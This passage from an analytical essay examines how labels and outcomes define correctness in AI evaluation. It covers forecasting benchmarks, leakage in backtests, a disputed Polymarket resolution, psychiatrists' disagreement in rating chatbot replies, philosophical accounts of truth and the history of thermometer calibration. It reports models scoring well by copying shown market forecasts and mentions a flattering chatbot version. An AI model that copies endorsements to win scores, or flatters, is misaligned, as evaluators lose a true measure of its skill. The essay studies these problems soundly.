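This is also the best forecast, since the Brier score is calculated from the recorded outcome. If *p* is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, the best forecast is 0.86. The forecaster still thinks the event is 90% likely, but 0.86 is her probability that the resolver will record it as having happened.

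The loss from ignoring him is small here, an average of 0.0016 per question, but it's larger at the extremes. A forecaster who knew every outcome and reported it with certainty would score 0.05, slightly worse than the 0.0475 scored by one who knew just as much but never went beyond 5% or 95%. Someone who also knew which results the resolver would get wrong could score a perfect 0 by predicting the recorded results. As in the example with 1,000 questions, matching the labels, mistakes included, earns a better score than being right. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, punishes certainty more severely, because a forecaster who says 100% gets an infinite penalty if the result is wrongly recorded as "no".

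Resolvers make mistakes in practice. Paleka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI search tool resolved 1–5% of questions incorrectly. Errors may also be biased in one direction. A resolver who relies on news reports will miss events that nobody reported but will seldom record an event that didn't happen. If he misses a fifth of the events that happen, the forecast that scores best on average for an event with a 90% chance is 72%.

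Even so, what happened doesn't depend on anyone's endorsement. If a resolver records the wrong winner of an election, the vote count can expose the mistake. Until then, the forecaster who named the real winner has a bad score despite being right. How much such evidence helps depends on whether anyone can reopen the record.

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test in which every question is still open when the models answer it. The questions are of two kinds. Market questions come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two other platforms where people bet on events or forecast them. Dataset questions, such as whether a country will have more riots next month than usual, come from templates that a program fills in from public records. For dataset questions, forecasters give a probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten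 years ahead. A new round starts every two weeks, and a program checks for results every night.

The program resolves dataset questions to the latest available figures, so if a database's maintainers correct a count, the scores reflect the correction. People decided which disturbances to count as riots, but they did so without knowing what any model had predicted.

Market questions can stay open for years. ForecastBench originally scored an open question against the platform's crowd forecast from the day before, then replaced that forecast with the actual result once the question resolved. Until then, a model scored well by agreeing with the crowd. Karger and colleagues justify this by noting that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

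The human comparison group consisted of 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The public's median forecast scored 0.121 in 2024, about the same as the best model's.

| Results | Measure | Superforecasters | Leading AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| October 2025 | Brier score adjusted for difficulty (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
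| August 2026, market questions only | Brier Index (higher is better) | 75.6 | 76.6 (Cassi) |

The Brier Index is a newer scale on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. Cassi is a system that gathers recent information and combines forecasts from several models. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The institute, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems and superforecasters answered different questions and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

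Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update as a team. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasting, but its objection to the old comparison is sound. Other contests also suggest that AI and top human forecasters are close. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots in a separate Metaculus contest that summer, but by a margin that chance could easily produce.

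### Copying the crowd

A model on ForecastBench has no label to copy, but on many runs its prompt includes the market's current forecast. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it was shown. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted exactly the market's figure. This is endorsement-tracking, and it put GPT-4.5 first among the models on market questions because the markets are usually about right.

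A good score doesn't show how the model got its answer. The disagreement items here are the questions on which the model and the market differ, and the outcome of the event, rather than a second panel, determines which was closer.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, makes roughly this comparison. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The scoring formula uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, but the prompts contained the price from ten days earlier, so Dominus isn't quite right to say that the 442 lost to the price they were shown. In a fairer comparison that allows for this, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries still scored no better than they would have by copying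 the older price.

Without the market price, ForecastBench's own simple models did barely better than guessing, typically scoring 51.5 on the Brier Index. With it they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. The superforecasters also saw the prices. On the 57 of their market questions that have since resolved, their Brier score was 0.083, better than the market's 0.100. Evidence of this kind could show that forecasters track the truth better than the crowd does, although 57 questions are not many.

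### Tests on events that have already happened

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often test models on past ones. They give the model only what people knew on some earlier date and ask it to forecast what happened next. But the answer already exists, and if it leaks, the model has a label to copy.

Paleka and colleagues found several kinds of leak. Search engines can restrict results to pages dated before a certain day, but publishers update old pages without changing the date. Later events also influence the results. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of until the pandemic. A model's training data may also extend past the cutoff its developer states. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, replied that it didn't know when Joe Biden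 had met Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They concede that this may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a November visit.

More recent work finds that leaks are hard to rule out. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that restricting a model to dated information doesn't remove what it absorbed in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank and seems to infer that inflation is about to rise. If its training text included commentary from 2022, it may instead be remembering that inflation rose.

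The choice of questions can give away answers even if neither the search tool nor the model leaks them. Suppose that in 2025 a tester reuses a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester already knows the answer in 2025, it can only be "no". Early resolution gives away the answer in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another.

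Writing questions afterwards from news reports creates a different bias, because newspapers report what happened and seldom what didn't. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself is a hint that the answer is probably yes. On questions from that dataset, even weak classifiers could get over 80% right by using such hints.

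To avoid the problem with early answers, Paleka and colleagues recommend using a past question only if the tester could have confirmed the answer by now, whatever it turned out to be. This rule excludes the question about the Queen until 2026. They say they can't prove that the faults inflated any particular result, but that the results are hard to trust while the faults remain.

### Training on what happened

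Developers can also use outcomes as rewards, just as RLVR uses software tests. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes models trained on 100,000 yes/no questions, 10,000 of them real and the rest synthetic. The models received news articles from before the prediction date. The best system, which combined seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190 on later questions, better than much larger models of the time.

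*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model makes four separate attempts at each forecast. Once the result is known, a program rewards each attempt by its logarithmic score minus the average score of the four. The program limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% so that no score can be infinite.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) also trains the model to look for evidence. The training used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with filters to keep out anything published after each question's cutoff, and rewarded the model by its Brier score. The model's searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, and its calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often things happened, improved by 30–40%. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. With so few questions, that is effectively a tie, but the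 trained model is smaller and cost about 5% as much to run.

This kind of training avoids the main fault in Wen and colleagues' set-up, because persuasive reasoning can't change whether a bill passed. But Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained on past events may get a question right by remembering instead of forecasting. For example, if it has just been trained on who won an election, it can use that result to help answer a later training question about who won the primaries.

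The reward also comes from the resolver's record. Random errors in that record will mostly average out over thousands of questions, but consistent errors will not, and a model can learn their pattern as easily as it learns about elections. For the model trained on Polymarket questions, the record is Polymarket's final resolution of each question.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had dressed in military style since the Russian invasion. The market would resolve to "Yes" if someone photographed or filmed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June and credible reporting confirmed it, according to Vuk Digital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025). In late June he wore what 404 Media describes as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO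 summit.

Vuk Digital, which argued for "Yes", said that Polymarket itself and more than 50 news outlets had called the outfit a suit. But holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, not news outlets, resolve disputes on Polymarket. They vote by staking their tokens, so someone with more tokens has more votes. Those who vote with the majority gain a little from the stakes of those who don't.

Some people proposed "Yes" and others disputed it, so the token holders voted on the question more than once. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that about 93% and 94% of the voting power went to "No Suit Yet" in the disputes of 25 and 30 June, and that 93% went to "No Suit" and 5% to "Yes" in the last dispute, which began on 4 July. The market closed as "No" on 8 July.

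Traders had bought and sold $242 million of shares by then. Much of that was the same shares changing hands repeatedly, so the losses were smaller, but they were large enough to make people angry. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that one user called the outcome the biggest scam in Polymarket's history and accused large UMA holders of manipulating the vote. The same article reports that the voters had a precedent from May, when they ruled that a similar outfit Zelenskyy wore in Rome was not a suit. A defender of the system told Craig, a reporter for DL News, that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules because they want the system to last.

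The photographs show what he wore. Whether it was a suit depends on how people use the word, and borderline cases may have no answer. Whether credible reporting called it a suit is much easier to check, by reading the reports. On that point the "Yes" side seems to have had the better case, though the rule also required an actual suit, and the voters could say that newspapers use the word loosely. But even with 50 news articles, the "Yes" side had no way to make the evidence count without tokens. By contrast, a student in the examination audits who had the right chapter of the Pharmacopeia could reasonably expect to get an answer changed.

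Traders understood this, and in the final days nobody paid more than 20 cents for a "Yes" share, which would pay a dollar if the market resolved to "Yes". Anyone who was certain that he had worn a suit, but expected the voters to stick to their precedent, would still have been right to sell. The vote made the "Yes" shares worthless without changing what he had worn. The formula for resolver error applies here, with an ε far above 0.05 for this question.

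### Questions that endorsement settles by design

Some forecasts are about what experts will endorse. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panel whether most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. People disagree so much about what AGI means that a direct question about whether it exists might never resolve, but a question about the panel's view can be resolved by counting votes.

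The drawback is that the forecast is about the panel's judgment. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will exist by some date. She puts the chance that most panellists will say it exists at 70% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Her forecast should be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%, which is the chance that most panellists will say AGI exists, not the chance that it does. The arithmetic is the same as for a resolver who makes mistakes, except that the panel can't be wrong about whether most of its members agree. It can still be wrong about whether AGI exists, at least if the term is definite enough.

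Reciprocal scoring does without events altogether. Ezra Karger and three colleagues proposed it in 2021 for questions that nobody will be able to resolve in time. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters and is scored on how close she gets. The hope is that the others are also trying to work out the truth, so that her best guess at their answer is her best guess at the truth. The QuALITY readers who earned a bonus for matching the majority had a similar incentive.

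Reciprocal scoring encourages a forecaster to answer honestly as long as she doesn't expect the others to be wrong. If she thinks the true probability is 5% but knows that most people in the field believe a popular study that implies 20%, she should answer 20%. Under the Brier formula, with the other group's median in place of the outcome, her penalty is then zero, while an honest 5% gives her a penalty of 0.0225. ForecastBench's scoring against the crowd had the same weakness while a question stayed open, but the event could later correct the score, whereas pure reciprocal scoring has no such correction.

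Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives the example of LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, an interest rate that lenders used to price loans around the world. Each day a panel of banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. LIBOR was the average of their estimates after the highest and lowest had been dropped, so it was not necessarily a rate that anyone had paid. Traders put a lot of effort into predicting it, and a trader who forecast the average correctly was right about LIBOR even if every bank had misjudged its own costs.

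Kucharski contrasts this kind of target with the weight of an ox, which hundreds of people guessed at a livestock show that Francis Galton reported on in 1907. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. If the show had awarded its prize for the guess closest to the average, the result would hardly have changed. But if everyone had guessed 200 pounds too high, the prize would have gone to someone who was wrong about the ox's weight.

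LIBOR was an average of banks' estimates, each of which was supposed to reflect what the bank would have to pay to borrow. In 2012 Barclays paid about £290 million in penalties after submitting false estimates to benefit its traders and protect its reputation. Regulators could punish it only because an estimate can be false. The average was LIBOR by definition, but it could still be wrong as a measure of what borrowing cost.

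### Questions that resolve late or never

The people who most want forecasts often want them about choices, such as what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. If the city doesn't cut the budget, the forecast can't be scored, and a prediction market has to refund its bets. Scored forecasts therefore come only from cities that made the cut, much as test results come only from patients whom doctors chose to test.

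Even a resolved forecast of this kind may not answer the question behind it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of whether the US economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. They might win because the economy is already bad, in which case "yes" could be a good forecast without showing what their victory would cause. To resolve the causal question, someone would have to observe the same year with the other party in power. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This lets them score causal forecasts, although skill at the game may not carry over to economics.

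Other questions resolve too late. ForecastBench's longest forecasts run for ten years, so the first of them will come due in 2034. By then the models that made them will be long obsolete, as will most of the decisions the forecasts might have informed. If a forecast that humanity will survive the century is wrong, nobody will be left to score it.

For such questions, people usually rely on the forecaster's record with shorter ones. This is reasonable, but it assumes that skill at predicting next month's election carries over to predicting the next 50 years, or from politics to other fields. Astral Codex Ten points to AI as a field where it apparently hasn't. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September. One surprise doesn't refute a 5% forecast, but forecasters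 with excellent records have underestimated AI progress every year. Because these failures are probably connected, we can't tell even from several of them whether the method is wrong or the forecasters have had one long run of bad luck.

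## Psychiatrists rating chatbot replies, where no outcome settles the matter

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score chatbots' replies to messages about mental health. Unlike a ten-year forecast, which can be checked once the ten years are up, these scores can never be checked against an outcome. The researchers invented the messages, so there is no user whose later health could show which replies did good.

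The messages covered ten kinds of risk, such as a chatbot supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with a delusion, and varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the writer described it. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 prompts, for a total of 360 replies. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the rubric, scoring practice replies and discussing where they differed. Each then scored every reply alone on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The researchers interviewed them afterwards.

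### What the intraclass correlation measures

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from differences between the things scored. For a single rater, the version that Jafari and colleagues use is

ICC = *V*(replies) ÷ [*V*(replies) + *V*(raters) + *V*(rest)]

Each *V* is a variance. The first covers differences between replies that the raters agree on, and the second covers differences in the raters' overall strictness. The third covers everything else, including accidental errors and one rater's particular liking for one reply.

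Suppose one psychiatrist scores three replies 3, 4 and 5, and another scores the same replies 1, 2 and 3. The variance is 1 for replies, 2 for raters and 0 for the residual, so the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is the replies' share of the total variance, is 1/3. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, even though both psychiatrists rank the replies in the same order.

| Quality | ICC, single rater | Mean score, Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
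|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

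All eight ICC values are poor, but the ICC can be low even when raters score closely, if the replies they score are much alike. Most of these replies scored near the top for harm. On average, a score lay about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores, roughly the spread of 5, 4 and 4.

Averaging several raters divides the last two variances by the number of raters, so the ICC rises. Over all eight qualities, it was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three, and the same formula gives about 0.85 for fifteen. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated simulated counselling, and the ICC on one measure rose from 0.25 for a single expert to 0.84 for the average. A figure like 0.84 suggests that another 15 experts would produce similar averages. It doesn't show that the averages are right, because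 the ICC counts an error that all the experts share as a difference between replies.

### Where the psychiatrists differed most

The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, meaning whether a reply makes clear what a chatbot can't do and when to see a professional. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. C told the interviewers that a reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional to score high. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

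Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A asks first whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B asks whether it would lead the person to seek help. Psychiatrist C asks whether it would suit people whose culture and circumstances the chatbot has no information about. The researchers call these positions coherent and legitimate, and doubt that more discussion would lead to agreement unless one of the psychiatrists gave up their philosophy.

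They also report a "high-stakes paradox", because the psychiatrists differed more over replies about suicide than over those about ADHD. The gap is small, at 0.14 of a point (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). The psychiatrists differed very slightly more over replies about hallucinations than over those about suicide.

Another statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203 for boundaries. Alpha compares disagreement about the same reply with disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole set, and 0 means the raters agreed no better than random. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as one rater scoring high where others scored low, but it can also occur when one rater is consistently stricter than another. If we treat their scores as ordinary numbers, the two psychiatrists in the small example have an alpha of 0, and a wider gap in strictness would make it negative.

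The rubric may explain some of this disagreement. Its description of a 4 on boundaries begins with "Clear role statement", so A's 4s look generous for replies that only suggest seeing someone. C's 2s don't fit well either, because the description of a 2 includes both having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly recommends a doctor doesn't fit anywhere on the scale, so each psychiatrist had to decide which half of a description to ignore.

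The harm scores also make it harder to explain the disagreement by the psychiatrists' different philosophies. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores to mean that C saw the most harm, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere, but their published rubric defines a 5 as "No foreseeable harm". If C used the scale as printed, the strictest psychiatrist rated the replies safest, and if C reversed it, part of the disagreement comes from that mistake.

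### Error, variation and absent judgement

This kind of disagreement has at least three possible explanations. Some of the psychiatrists may be wrong. Each may be right by a different clinical standard. Or a psychiatrist may have had no settled judgement on the point and given a number because the form required one.

Nina Vasan, one of the study's researchers, takes the second view in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), saying that none of the experts is necessarily wrong. Her group later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who also split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues more generally that treating disagreement as noise mistakes pluralism for error. But the split at the conference is compatible with all three readings,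 including a mistake common in the profession.

To separate the readings, it helps to treat a label as a measurement. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, do this by listing what can make labels vary:

- the truth about the item, if there is one that all raters share
- a rater's own stable view of that item
- how hard the item is for everyone
- a rater's general habits, such as strictness
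- passing influences such as tiredness

On the first reading, the second entry is either absent or a mistake, while on the second reading it is large and legitimate. On the third, a rater's view of an item changes from one occasion to the next. Having people rate the same items twice would test this, but Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists scored each reply only once. Their data therefore can't distinguish a firm opinion about a reply from a passing impression.

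Chew and colleagues tried their method on a dataset that included a second round. Four annotators had labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, and explained their choices. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on the others, but the odds that an annotator later rejected her own label were about a third lower. (The researchers identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves, which may exaggerate the first figure.) The annotators seem to have read the ambiguous pairs differently from one another and stood by their readings.

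Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared one, but the evidence looks more mixed. By their formula, the variance between labellers and between labeller-judge pairs should far exceed the variance between items. Those variances were 0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, some of whom may just be harsher than others. The researchers warn that two people may keep agreeing because they share a rule of thumb or are both specialists, so they call the result evidence for plural readings, not proof.

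The best evidence for the third reading comes from annotators who aren't specialists. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in which one person scored the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They attributed 25 of these to the person having no preference and 14 to a preference made up on the spot. One annotator gave a chatbot's answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons between prompts with the same meaning but different wording. One person scored two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0 for harm.

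These figures don't show how common absent judgements are, because the 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent and the researchers classified them by their own judgement. Repeated rating also can't show which of the other two readings is right. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency, whether or not that is what the question meant.

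Telling error apart from a difference in standards would require giving the psychiatrists the same information and seeing whether they still disagree. If A lowers a score after rereading the words "Clear role statement", the original score was a mistake by A's own standard. C's standard may rest partly on a belief about how disclaimers affect users, and C might relax it on learning that disclaimers drive people away from help. If A and C agreed about what a reply says and what it would do, but still scored it differently, they would have different standards. Another test is to write down each psychiatrist's standard beforehand and see whether an outsider can use it to predict the scores. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their frameworks in advance, but in their own study they learned the psychiatrists' frameworks from interviews after the scoring, when people may make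 their reasons sound neater than they were.

The existing data suggest different readings for different scores. C's boundary scores fit the second reading fairly well, because C stated a rule and gave almost every reply the score that rule implied. B's empathy and boundary scores correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A's and 0.05 for C's. Empathy and boundaries are supposed to be separate qualities, so B may have judged each reply as a whole and had no separate view of its boundaries. Some of the harm scores may simply be mistakes.

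Agreement also depends on the question. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters had an ICC of 0.82 for the stage a model had reached in recognising a problem, but 0.37 for emotional support. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians using a safety rubric that its designers had narrowed and arranged as a flow of questions. Poor agreement therefore isn't inevitable in mental health. A narrower rubric can remove misunderstandings, but it can also get raters to apply the same standard whether or not that standard is good. Jafari and colleagues raise a similar objection to longer training sessions, because they think the resulting agreement could reflect conformity instead of independent judgement.

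### When responses make the answer true

If some of these disagreements come from psychiatrists using different standards, there may be no further fact about the reply for them to get wrong. The constitution claim, that endorsement makes an answer true, is most plausible in these cases, and philosophers have a careful version of it.

A property is response-dependent if what makes something have it is that certain people would respond to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Being too salty is response-dependent, unlike containing a certain amount of salt. Roughly, a soup is too salty if people with a normal sense of taste would find it so in ordinary circumstances. If everyone's tastes changed permanently, whether the soup is too salty would change too, as on the second option in the *Euthyphro*.

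Even so, a whole panel of cooks can be wrong about the soup if they all have colds, and soup that nobody tastes can still be too salty. An answer is true if suitable people *would* endorse it in suitable conditions, and an actual panel's verdict is only a guide to what they would endorse.

Other philosophers have tied truth in general to what inquiry would support. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce identified the truth with the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He allowed that people might perversely accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasts, but held that even this would not make it the opinion to which sufficient investigation leads.

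Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), described truth as an idealisation of rational acceptability. He compared the ideal conditions to a frictionless plane, which nobody can build but which people can approximate. It was probably rational to believe 3,000 years ago that the Earth was flat, he wrote, but that did not make it true then. (Putnam later abandoned this account of truth.)

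In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright calls a statement superassertible if we have, or could get, a justification for it that would survive any further scrutiny and any improvement in our information. This definition doesn't require an ideal end point of inquiry. Wright proposes that truth may amount to superassertibility in some subjects and to something more in others.

On all three views, the psychiatrists' scores can be wrong. Raters could judge a reply better if they knew who received it and what that person did next. B said that raters had to imagine the recipient and might each imagine someone different. A said that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. If later information could overturn a score, then the score is evidence of what better-placed judges would say and doesn't itself make the reply good. That evidence is probably not very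 strong when the rater sees only one message and one reply and has no access to the patient.

On these views, if A and C mean the same thing by "adequate boundaries", at most one of their verdicts on a given reply can be true, because at most one would survive further inquiry. Perhaps neither would, and then neither is true. If they mean different things, both verdicts may survive because they answer different questions, and a dataset should record two labels. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which in the rubric describes a reply with a partial disclaimer, although neither psychiatrist said the reply had one.

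### The realist's objection

Realists about truth hold that a claim can be true even if no inquiry could establish it. For example, a woman who read a chatbot's reply one night either felt slightly better for an hour or didn't, but if she has since forgotten, no investigation may be able to find out. Asking her at the time might not have helped, because the questions could have changed how she felt. Realists also say that the other views reverse the order of explanation. On the realist view, competent investigators agree that an overdose is dangerous because the danger is already there.

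Peirce answered the problem of lost facts by saying that we can't tell in advance which questions would remain unanswered if we investigated far enough. That is reasonable advice to an investigator, but it doesn't guarantee that every fact leaves a trace.

Wright's approach allows a better answer, which is to concede overdoses and forgotten moods to the realist and defend the view only where it is plausible, as it is for tact. It is hard to say what would make a reply tactless if nobody, however well informed and attentive, would ever find it so. Wright offers a test that he calls cognitive command. A subject passes if any disagreement that isn't due to vagueness must involve a failing on somebody's part, such as missed evidence or bad reasoning. Two people who disagree about whether a joke is funny may have no such failing.

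A determined realist could still hold that a reply can insult someone's dignity even if no one would ever mind. The realist's dispute with Wright may be impossible to settle, but on both views an actual panel can be wrong, because it can miss the facts (for the realist) or what would survive further scrutiny (for Wright).

### Accuracy, safety and tone

| Part of a reply's quality | What would make a score right | What could overrule the psychiatrists |
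|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The medical facts | Clinical trials and other direct evidence |
| Chance of harm | What users would do after reading it | Following real users |
| How much risk to accept | Disputed | Better-informed reflection, or someone with authority to decide |
| Tone | How users would take it, at least on reflection | The users |
| Disclaimers | The words of the reply, and a rule about what it must say | Rereading the reply, or whoever sets the rule |

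Low agreement doesn't show which account applies. Correctness and empathy had the same ICC, 0.204, although correctness is the more factual of the two. The rubric's example of the worst kind of error is telling someone that cold plunges cure psychosis and that he should stop his medication, which would be wrong even if the whole panel rated it correct.

Each score on the likelihood-of-harm scale is a forecast. A 4 means a 1–20% chance that a user would act on harmful content, and a 2 means a 51–80% chance. Researchers could in principle test these forecasts on real users, but exposing people to replies that may harm them would be hard to justify, and suicide is rare enough that a study would need very many users.

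Tone is the quality most likely to be response-dependent, but the responses that matter are mostly the user's. A psychiatrist who scores empathy is predicting how someone in distress would take the reply, and experience with patients may make her good at it. The user's first reaction doesn't settle whether the tone was right, since people liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

A safety rating combines a prediction with a choice. Suppose A and C agreed that adding a disclaimer to every reply would stop two users in a hundred from relying on a chatbot when they needed a doctor, and would make five others close the chat. They could still disagree about whether to add it, and following more users wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A regulator or developer can decide what the chatbot will do, under what Coyne calls the authority model, but C could accept that decision as binding and still think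 it wrong.

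## How thermometers were tested before there was a correct thermometer

The psychiatrists had no outcome that could show which of their scores were right. Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature, because nobody had a thermometer known to be correct to test the others against. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how they made progress anyway.

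### Why nobody could test the mercury

The maker of a mercury thermometer marks the mercury's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in the steam from boiling water as 100, then divides the distance between them into 100 equal parts. The marks in between are right only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking this by plotting the mercury's volume against the true temperature requires a thermometer already known to be right. A good theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but as Chang points out in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, physicists needed a trustworthy thermometer to test the theory.

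Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Physicists can't observe a quantity X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, using a law X = *f*(Y). To test the law, they would have to know X by some other means. The liquid also makes a large difference. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, gives readings from mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that agree at 0 and 100. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26.

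Even the boiling point of water was hard to establish as a fixed point. In 1776, when the Royal Society set up a committee on the problem, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked it. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before boiling explosively. Steam at a standard pressure proved more reliable as a fixed point than boiling water.

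De Luc also tried to test the liquids by mixing water. A mixture of equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should settle halfway between them, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. By his calculations, a mercury thermometer would read 38.6 at that temperature, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. He wrote of mercury, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers."

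But De Luc had assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. The chemist John Dalton thought it didn't, and that the mixture should be warmer than De Luc supposed. The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that the mixture should be cooler. Anyone who disliked De Luc's result could therefore blame the assumption instead of the thermometer.

### What Regnault did

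Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, published a test in 1847 that needed almost no theory of heat. He called the property he was testing for comparability. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. The test went roughly like this:

1. Choose a type of thermometer, such as mercury in glass.
2. Build several that differ in some feature that shouldn't affect the temperature, such as the kind of glass.
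3. Set each one to 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam.
4. Heat them to the same higher temperatures and compare the readings.
5. Reject the type if the readings differ by more than experimental error. If they agree, vary something else.

Mercury failed. The table compares two of his mercury thermometers, one made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi and the other of ordinary glass.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
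|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
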